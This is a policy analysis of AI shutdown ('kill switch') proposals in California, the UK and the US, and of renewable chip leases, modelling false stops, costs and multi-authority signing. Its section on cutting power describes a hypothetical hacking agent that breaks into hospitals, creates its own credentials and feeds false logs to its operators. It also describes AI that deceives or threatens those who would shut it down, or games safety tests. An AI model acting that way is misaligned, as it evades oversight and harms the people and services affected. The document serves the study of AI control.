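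California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on 18 September. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to AI safety law. The agency had to consider, among other ideas, a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, which an independent organisation would keep testing. The order revived parts of a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

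On 18 November, California Governor Newsom released recommendations under which companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and use. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

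These remain recommendations in December 2026. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. The testers may take longer to put in place, since the executive order gives the agency until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for organisations that want to do the testing.

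Repeated testing could become a kind of lease if a company were allowed to run a model only while it held a recent test certificate. The permission would then lapse unless the testers renewed it. But the governor's office describes the emergency power as an order to shut down, so a company could presumably keep running its model until the state gave that order.

### Britain's rejected proposal

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to add a shutdown power to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with the support of 11 other MPs, including two Conservatives. Under the text in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), a minister could direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems there, if AI had helped to compromise an important computer system and this posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament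 within seven days.

The amendment covers practical matters that the American bill leaves to later rules. Data centres would need to have shutdown equipment and a secure channel for receiving the minister's direction, and to hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, a data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before it could resume. This gives the state some of the advantage of a lease, because a data centre would run by default only until the minister ordered a shutdown, and would then stay off until it met these conditions.

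A-Team Insight noted that the government had not endorsed the amendment. In September, Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. The government rejected the idea on 11 September, and the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, says the government's reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere. This is a good argument against relying on a national ban to contain a model, but a weaker one against a power to stop a particular system running in a British data centre and attacking a hospital.

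The government later proposed its own amendment on 19 October, to help ministers learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers plan to consult the industry and settle the details in later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that an October clause in the same bill would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

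### Chips and Nvidia's objection

A separate American bill, the Chip Security Act, deals with hardware. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would mainly require export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Location checks could alert officials to a smuggled chip but would not stop it from working.

Nvidia objects to any mechanism that would let outsiders disable its chips. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote on the company's blog in August 2025 that kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors. He distinguished them from features such as remote wiping on a phone, which the owner chooses and controls.

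The security argument is strongest against a single key that can disable every chip. Dividing that power among several keys reduces the danger but doesn't answer Reber's other point, because an operating licence works against a resisting owner only if the owner cannot turn it off. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object. Days before the blog post, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged back doors in chips it sold there.

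### Why officials could not quickly cut the power

If a company refused an order to stop, officials might try to cut off its electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law. They place it last on a ladder of six responses:

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
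|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| 4. Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or is out of reach, and a court order takes time |
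| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet and data centre companies | Officials miss one of many connections, or lack clear legal powers |
| 6. Cut the power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses machines abroad |

Backup power could keep a data centre running if officials cut its grid connection. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing theirs. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot.

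To illustrate the problem, Colgan and colleagues describe a mid-sized firm that adapts another company's model for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's original developer has no control over the agent and cannot stop it.

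The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help much in this case. The developer might be large enough for the bill to cover, but it could not carry out the order. The firm that could carry it out would probably earn less than $500 million from the system, which is too little for the bill to cover it. Homeland Security could close this gap when it revised the definitions, but only if somebody had noticed it by then.

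Several steps on the ladder can also fail for the same reason. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI system could deceive its operators, persuade or threaten the people who might shut it down, and damage the computers that would carry out the order. An estimate that treated each step as an independent safeguard would therefore overstate the chance of a successful shutdown. Cutting the power would not work against an agent that could move to new machines faster than officials could find it.

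### Who decides, and on what grounds

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by the legal site Lawfare, think the decision itself is still dangerously unclear. They ask who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The three proposals answer differently:

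| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's plan | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | The state | A government minister |
| What stops? | Some or all uses of a large company's AI system | A dangerous AI model | A data centre, or AI systems there |
| On what grounds? | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | An emergency | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to a catastrophic risk |
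| Who can review it? | The department, then a federal appeals court | Left to legislation | The High Court, if officials step in to enforce the rules themselves |

Anyone setting up a renewal system would have to settle the same questions before granting the first lease. They would also have to decide what an operator must show to continue when nothing has gone wrong, a question that does not arise with a stop order.

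### What renewal would change

Under all three proposals, an AI system keeps running until officials decide to stop it, so the operator benefits if they are slow, uncertain or divided. Under a renewal rule, the operator would have to seek permission to keep the system running, so delay would work against the operator.

Suppose officials become suspicious of a system whose operator renews its 24-hour lease every 12 hours. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, they would have to establish that an incident had occurred and issue an order. If the company refused to obey, they would have to hold a hearing before fining it, or ask the Attorney General to sue. With a lease, they could decline to renew while they investigated, and permission would end 12 to 24 hours after that decision. If the chips enforced the lease, as in the operating-licence proposals, the shutdown would not depend on the company's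 cooperation.

If a company cooperated, ordering it to shut down a model would be faster than withholding renewal. Its engineers might be able to stop the model in minutes, whereas a system with a lease could keep running until the lease expired. A government that adopted leases would therefore still want the power to order shutdowns.

In the Brown example, a lease on the rented chips would let officials stop the agent without the data centre's help, and a backup generator would not keep the chips running without a licence. Officials would need to know which chips the agent was using, but not where the building was. Renewal would not reveal the problem by itself, however. If the authority relied on the firm's false logs, it would keep approving the agent until a victim raised the alarm.

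American law could also let an AI system keep running because an agency had not decided on its renewal. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire before the agency's final decision if the holder has applied for renewal properly and on time. If that rule applied to AI leases, Congress would have to write an exception before an agency's inaction could stop a system, and companies would have good reason to oppose it.

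### How an authority could misuse silence

An authority can stop computing quickly by not renewing its lease, but this power is easy to abuse. Under the American bill, Homeland Security would have to explain a stop order to Congress. With a lease, an authority that wanted to pressure a company could leave the renewal unsigned and blame a backlog. If the lease lasted 24 hours, officials could repeat the threat every day, perhaps to obtain customers' data or make the company drop a lawsuit. The company might give in before a court could hear the case.

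US officials already have powers that can lead an AI company to suspend its models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models after Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards on one of them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call. The department lifted the controls later that month.

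The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend American companies' main AI products with little notice. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) presents the directive as further evidence that more stable regulation is needed. A badly drafted lease could overreach in the same way, because a company that could not check one condition might have to stop serving all its customers.

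Favouritism would be harder to spot than an outright refusal. An authority could renew one company's leases at once and keep its rival waiting until the last hour, so that the rival had to pause long training runs or warn its customers of a possible halt. Established companies might also gain influence over the authority and press for conditions that newcomers could not afford to meet. An authority that depended on the industry for its staff and technical advice might instead be too lenient and renew every lease.

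The people who depend on an AI system could suffer most from a dispute they had no part in. If a hospital used a model to help read scans, a lease that expired because of a dispute over an unrelated use of the same model could interrupt the hospital's work. The American bill tries to limit this kind of harm by requiring Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and allowing it to have users moved to a backup system or an earlier version. If a lease simply expired, all users would be cut off regardless of the risk.

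Leases could also give one country power over another's services. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* quotes Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, who says dependence on foreign technology already gives other countries an effective kill switch over Britain's infrastructure. Proton, a Swiss company that sells privacy services, surveyed businesses in Britain and Europe and found that 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. Civo and Proton both gain if customers leave American providers, but the concern is reasonable. If an American agency renewed the licences of chips in Britain, it could stop British services during a political dispute without anyone in Britain agreeing.

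### Possible safeguards

Requiring signatures from any three of five authorities would guard against lost and stolen keys and prevent any single authority from stopping the work by failing to sign. The authorities would need to be independent, since five agencies answering to the same president could all refuse on that president's instructions. Putting them in different countries would ease the fear of foreign control, but a deliberate stop would then need three governments to refuse renewal, and some might hesitate.

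Published criteria would make coercion and favouritism harder. The law could require renewal whenever an operator met listed conditions, such as passing a recent shutdown test, and allow refusal only on listed grounds. A public record of when each company applied and when the authority answered would help outsiders spot unequal treatment. The law could also require the authority to give written reasons for every missed renewal and report it to the legislature, as Sobel's amendment would require after a shutdown. The authority would then gain much less by letting a permission lapse without replying.

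Whether a company should keep running during its appeal is a harder question. Allowing it could leave a dangerous system running, while forbidding it could let a mistaken refusal do great harm before anyone corrected it. Under the American bill, a company that used its full 48 hours to petition could wait a week for the department's answer. One compromise would halt the disputed work during an appeal but grant short, limited leases to hospitals and other essential users. Sobel's amendment would also let the High Court order compensation in some cases, which could make up for some of the financial losses but not for harm to patients.

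## What renewable permission would cost a large training run

An example can quantify the trade-off between stopping a run quickly on purpose and stopping it often by mistake. Suppose a company is training a model on 10,000 chips, each of which stops computing if its lease lapses. The chips have to combine their results at every training step, so the whole run halts if one chip stops.

### Stop latency and false stops

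Let $T$ be the term of each lease and $r$ the interval between renewals. If the authority stops renewing leases, a chip that has just renewed can run for another $T$, and a chip that was about to renew can run for $T - r$. The longest a chip can keep running after the decision is therefore about $T$.

Suppose the authority has $\lambda$ accidental outages a year, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$. The chance that an outage lasts longer than $t$ is then $e^{-t/m}$. If the mean is one hour, 37% of outages last more than an hour and 14% last more than two.

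A chip whose renewal fails keeps trying, so it renews as soon as the authority returns. If the outage starts at a time $u$ after the last renewal, the chip has $T - u$ left and stops if the outage lasts longer than that. The outage is equally likely to start at any point between two renewals, so the chance of a stop is the average over all values of $u$ from 0 to $r$. If the whole run shares one lease, the expected number of false stops a year is

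$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{r}\int_0^r e^{-(T-u)/m}\,du \;=\; \lambda\,\frac{m}{r}\left(e^{-(T-r)/m}-e^{-T/m}\right)$$

The number is higher if each chip has its own lease and renews at its own time. With thousands of chips, one of them is nearly always about to renew and has only $T - r$ left. That chip's lapse halts the run, so the expected number is about

$$\lambda\, e^{-(T-r)/m}$$

The table gives the results for an authority with 12 outages a year that last an hour on average.

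| Term | Renewed every | Longest wait for a deliberate stop | False stops a year, one shared lease | False stops a year, separate leases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 1 hour | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 6 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours | 0.10 | 0.22 |

With a 5-minute lease, almost every outage halts the run. A one-hour lease only about halves the number of false stops, because many outages last longer than the 40 to 60 minutes the lease has left when they begin. With a 6-hour lease, the company would expect one false stop in about five to ten years.

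Renewing more often helps most when the term is long. If the chips with separate 6-hour leases renewed every 20 minutes instead of every 2 hours, they would always have at least 5 hours and 40 minutes left, and the expected number of false stops would fall from 0.22 a year to 0.04. The authority would have to handle six times as many requests. The longest wait for a deliberate stop would still be 6 hours, but the shortest would rise from 4 hours to 5 hours and 40 minutes.

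### Outages longer than the formula expects

Twelve outages a year is an assumption, since no authority of this kind exists yet. Published records of AI services give a rough check. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) counted 70 ChatGPT outages in the 19 months to August 2024, totalling 5,185 minutes, or about 44 a year with a mean of 74 minutes. Signing licences is much simpler than running a chatbot, so an authority might be more reliable. Google's Chubby cells failed about 32 times a year, but mostly for less than 30 seconds.

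The assumption that outage lengths follow an exponential distribution is less well supported than the assumed mean. In October 2025, according to AWS, customers had trouble reaching DynamoDB for 2 hours and 52 minutes, and the last of the lapsed server leases were restored 5 hours and 40 minutes after the fault began. The formula predicts an outage at least as long as the first period about every 18 months, and one at least as long as the second about every 24 years.

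Either outage would halt a run with a 5-minute or one-hour lease. A run with a 6-hour lease would survive the shorter outage, because every chip would have at least 4 hours left. The longer outage would halt a run whose chips had separate 6-hour leases. A run with one shared 6-hour lease would survive it only if the lease had been renewed in the 20 minutes before the fault, a chance of one in six. If chips renewed after a third of the term, leases would have to be longer than eight and a half hours to guarantee that the run survived the longer outage.

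Long outages also seem to be more common than the formula assumes. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of failures at AI companies, lists 709 disruptions lasting between one and 24 hours at 17 developers of AI models from January 2025 to October 2026. They averaged about 3.6 hours. Under an exponential distribution, the expected time remaining would be one hour however long an outage had already lasted, so the mean for this group would be 2 hours. The registry covers many kinds of AI services, so it gives only a rough indication of how a licensing authority would fail.

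To see how much this matters, suppose the authority still has 12 outages and 12 hours of downtime a year, but ten of the outages average 20 minutes and the other two average 4 hours and 20 minutes. With separate leases, the false stops change as follows:

| Term | All outages average 1 hour | Ten short outages and two long ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| 1 hour | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 6 hours | 0.22 | 0.79 |

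The one-hour lease now causes half as many false stops as the simple formula predicts, although most of them last much longer. The six-hour lease causes more than three times as many as predicted. The formula is therefore least accurate for long leases, which seem safest.

### The price of one false stop

Expired permission has already halted a large training run by accident. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, describes training a model on 6,144 chips across systems from different providers. The job crashed partway through when the credentials that identified it to those systems expired. Engineers changed the software to retry its requests to the control plane, but the fix missed a release deadline, so they had to add it during the run.

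A false stop harms the company in three ways. First, it loses the work done since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta normally saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. Each step takes about 20 seconds, so checkpoints are about 33 minutes apart and an unexpected stop loses about 17 minutes of work on average. If checkpoints were two hours apart, the average loss would be an hour.

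The company could avoid most of this loss. Leases expire at known times, unlike most chip failures, so the training software could save a checkpoint a minute or two before the first chip was due to stop. Frequent checkpoints would also work. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves a checkpoint at every step and slows training by less than 0.9%.

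Second, the chips sit idle until the authority returns. If outage lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour, the wait after the lease lapses also averages one hour, however long the lease. In practice, the wait could be far longer. With separate one-hour leases, the 5-hour-40-minute outage would have left the chips idle for 5 hours.

Third, the run has to restart. In Reflection's run, the median time from a failure to the first new step was 9.7 minutes: 5.5 to detect the fault and reschedule the job, and 4.2 to start the training software. The chips then took a median of 50 minutes to return to 95% of normal speed. Reflection puts the total at roughly an hour for a typical restart. Counting the full hour as lost overstates the loss, because the chips do useful work while they speed up. But some restarts failed, and in 19 cases the job crashed again before reaching full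 speed.

An hour of work on one of the newest chips costs about $10. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for Nvidia's B200 and $10.85 for its B300 on 28 November. Other measures are lower. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, finds a median advertised price of $5.45 for a group of recent chips that includes a consumer graphics card. The older H100 rented for $2.74 in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $10 each, the 10,000 chips cost $100,000 an hour:

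| Loss | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Work since the last checkpoint | 17 minutes | $28,000 |
| Waiting for the authority | 1 hour | $100,000 |
| Restarting | Up to 1 hour | $100,000 |
| Total | About 2.3 hours | $228,000 |

With separate leases, false stops would cost about $2.6 million a year under a 5-minute lease, $1.4 million under a one-hour lease and $50,000 under a 6-hour lease. Renting the chips for the year would cost $876 million, so even the shortest lease would add only about 0.3%. These figures leave out the cost of finishing the model late, which a company racing its competitors might care about more than the rent.

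### Compared with ordinary failures

A run of this size already stops several times a day. Reflection's job had to recover 103 times in 20.2 days. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements in which the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of chips. At Reflection's rate per chip, a run on 10,000 chips would therefore have about 3,000 interruptions a year. Salpekar and colleagues report a lower rate at Meta, where a run on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Assuming eight chips to a server, that rate would mean about 1,050 interruptions a year on 10,000 chips.

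Even the 5-minute lease, with its 11 false stops a year, would therefore increase interruptions by only about 1% at Meta's rate and 0.4% at Reflection's. ByteDance's best result was 97% productive time over three months on 9,600 chips. At that rate, about 263 hours would be lost in a full year. False stops would add about 26 hours with a 5-minute lease, 14 with a one-hour lease and half an hour with a 6-hour lease.

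Reflection lost much more to faults that its engineers could fix. Until late in the run, 73.2% of the time went into training steps that the company kept. After engineers adjusted the alerts, checkpoint frequency and detection of faulty hardware, the share rose to 92.3%.

The extra stops would barely change how often the company should save its work. *SPARe* gives a formula for the checkpoint interval that keeps a run working for the largest share of the time:

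$$T_c^{\star} = T_s + \sqrt{T_s^2 + 2T_s(T_f + T_r)}$$

Here $T_s$ is the time needed to save a checkpoint, $T_f$ the time between failures and $T_r$ the time needed to restart. If saving takes 1 minute, restarting takes 10 and the run fails every 174 minutes (Reflection's rate on 10,000 chips), the best interval between checkpoints is about 20 minutes. Adding 11 false stops a year shortens it by about 2 seconds.

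But false stops differ from ordinary failures in two ways. The training team cannot fix a fault at the authority, whereas it can replace a broken chip from its own spares. Companies also face little of this risk today. Errors in external services made up 0.2% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues recorded in three months of ByteDance's training jobs.

The other difference is that an outage at the authority affects every company at once. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) separates ordinary cloud failures, which hit an insurer's customers more or less independently, from a stressed case in which everyone who uses one provider loses service together. Insurers can spread the cost of independent failures across many customers, but a shared failure produces all the claims at once. If a million chips depended on one licensing authority, a single false stop of 2.3 hours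 would cost about $23 million at the same hourly price. The stop would last longer if the authority could not handle the surge of renewals, as happened at Amazon.

An outage can also prolong ordinary failures. The authority is down for 12 hours a year, so one to four of the run's usual interruptions would probably fall in that time. If the chips' allowances reset at power-on, as in Petrie's off-switch design, a server that had to power off for repair could not rejoin the run until the authority was back up.

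### Runs that can lose some of their chips

Some newer training systems keep running when a chip fails. Salpekar and colleagues describe one used at Meta. On 100,000 chips, a failure occurs about every 18 minutes and a full restart takes 10 minutes, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. Meta therefore divides the chips into 10 to 20 groups, called replicas, that each train a full copy of the model on different data. If a chip fails, its replica restarts while the others continue. This cut the delay from each failure to about 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

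Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that loosens the connection further. Groups of chips called learners train separately and send their results to a central program, which continues as long as a minimum number of them report. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, training with 16 learners made progress 99% of the time, compared with 42% for a single group that could shrink when chips failed.

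These designs protect a run when chips fail at different times, as the simulation assumed, but an outage at the authority affects every chip at once. Suppose the hypothetical run has ten replicas of 1,000 chips each, and every chip has its own one-hour lease, renewed every 20 minutes at random times. In each replica, the first lease would typically expire within a couple of seconds of the outage reaching 40 minutes. All ten replicas would therefore lose a chip at almost the same moment, and the run would halt much as it would have without the replicas.

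The company could benefit more by giving each replica one shared lease and spacing the renewals two minutes apart. In a long outage, the replicas would then stop one by one, between about 40 minutes and an hour into the outage. A 50-minute outage would stop about half of them, and the rest would keep training.

If the authority refused renewal for only some of the chips, perhaps because it did not know about the others, a run built on replicas could continue on the rest. To halt the run, the authority would have to identify enough chips to disable every replica and refuse to renew their permission.

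### Services that people use

Unlike the machines in a training run, the servers that answer users' questions can each work separately, so a lapsed lease on one need not stop the others. But a training run can make up the lost hours later, while a person who needs an answer during an outage may not be able to wait.

*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule of thumb that Google's engineers call the "rule of the extra 9". If a service cannot work without some other system, that system should have about one more nine of availability, so a service with a target of 99.99% needs dependencies that achieve 99.999%. The extra nine is needed because a service usually has several dependencies as well as faults of its own. A target of 99.99% allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. Five independent dependencies at 99.999% would use up about half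 of that, leaving the rest for the service's own failures.

An authority with 12 one-hour outages a year is available 99.86% of the time. A service that needed the authority's approval for every request could be no more available than that. A lease weakens this dependence because a server can keep working through the first part of an outage. Treynor and colleagues describe the same behaviour in a system that fails open on stored data for a while, then fails closed once the data is too old.

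The average server's downtime is the number of false stops under the shared-lease formula multiplied by the average wait for the authority to return:

| Term | Downtime a year, all outages averaging 1 hour | Downtime a year, ten short outages and two long ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 11.1 hours | 11.2 hours |
| 1 hour | 5.2 hours | 7.4 hours |
| 6 hours | 6 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Under the rule, a service with a 99.99% availability target could have about 5 minutes of downtime a year caused by the authority. With a 6-hour lease, downtime would be close to this limit if outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, but far above it if a few outages are long.

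Today's AI services have lower standards to meet. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that over the 90 days to early September 2026, ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time and OpenAI's APIs 99.94%. If the authority could cause only a tenth as much downtime as each service already has, its limit would be 3.2 hours a year for ChatGPT and 32 minutes for the APIs. With a one-hour lease, it would exceed both limits. With a six-hour lease, it would meet both if the lengths of its outages were exponentially distributed, but only ChatGPT's if it had two long outages a year.

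An authority could therefore give a training run a shorter lease than a service for users. But stopping a training run is seldom more urgent than stopping a service, because an AI system that is attacking other computers is already in use. If the service had a long lease, the authority would need a separate power to order an immediate shutdown.

### One authority or three

Several authorities could share the task of renewing leases, so that the work could continue if one failed. Suppose there are three, each available 99.9% of the time and each with a 90% chance of refusing renewal when a system ought to stop. Assume for now that their failures and mistakes are independent and that none refuses a renewal it should grant.

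Suppose three independent signers can renew a training run's permission, and each is unavailable 0.1% of the time and has a 90% chance of refusing when the run should stop. If any one of them may renew, permission is unavailable only when all three are down, a probability of one in a billion (0.001³), but a deliberate stop works only if all three refuse, a probability of 72.9% (0.9³). If all three must sign, permission is available 99.7% of the time (0.999³), and a deliberate stop fails only if all three wrongly renew, a probability of 0.1% (0.1³).

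Requiring two signatures avoids the worst of both. Permission is unavailable only if at least two authorities are down:

$$3 \times 0.001^2 \times 0.999 + 0.001^3 \approx 0.000003$$

A stop works if at least two refuse:

$$3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 + 0.9^3 = 0.972$$

| Who must sign | Renewal available | Downtime a year | A deliberate stop works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single authority | 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 90% |
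| Any one of three | 99.9999999% | 0.03 seconds | 72.9% |
| Any two of three | 99.9997% | 1.6 minutes | 97.2% |
| All three | 99.7% | 26 hours | 99.9% |

Requiring approval from two out of three authorities is better on both counts than relying on a single authority. The table shows the authorities' downtime, and a lease would keep the chips running through much of it.

Real failures are never fully independent. *The Calculus of Service Availability* makes this point about stored data. Three copies that are each available 99.9% of the time would in theory reach 99.9999999% together, but a network fault can cut off several at once. Treynor and colleagues suggest that two different systems close together may be safer than two copies of the same system far apart. AWS ran its DNS program in three separate zones, yet two of the copies interacted and caused the October 2025 outage. In September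 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within hours. Notebookcheck found no confirmed cause and noted that outsiders can hardly tell which services share a supplier.

Suppose a tenth of each authority's downtime comes from a cause that takes down all three, such as a faulty update to software they share. With two signatures required, downtime rises from 1.6 minutes a year to about 54. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so adding a fourth or fifth authority with the same software would hardly help.

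The authorities can also make the same mistake about when to refuse. They might all rely on a company's false logs, or on the same test that an AI system has learned to pass. Suppose all three are deceived together in 5% of emergencies, their other errors are independent, and each correctly refuses in 90% of emergencies overall. Then a stop works 94.2% of the time if renewal needs two signatures and 95.0% if it needs all three. Requiring the third signature would add 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a successful stop and about 24 hours a year to the downtime. Giving one authority its own inspectors and source of evidence would increase the chance of a successful stop by more.
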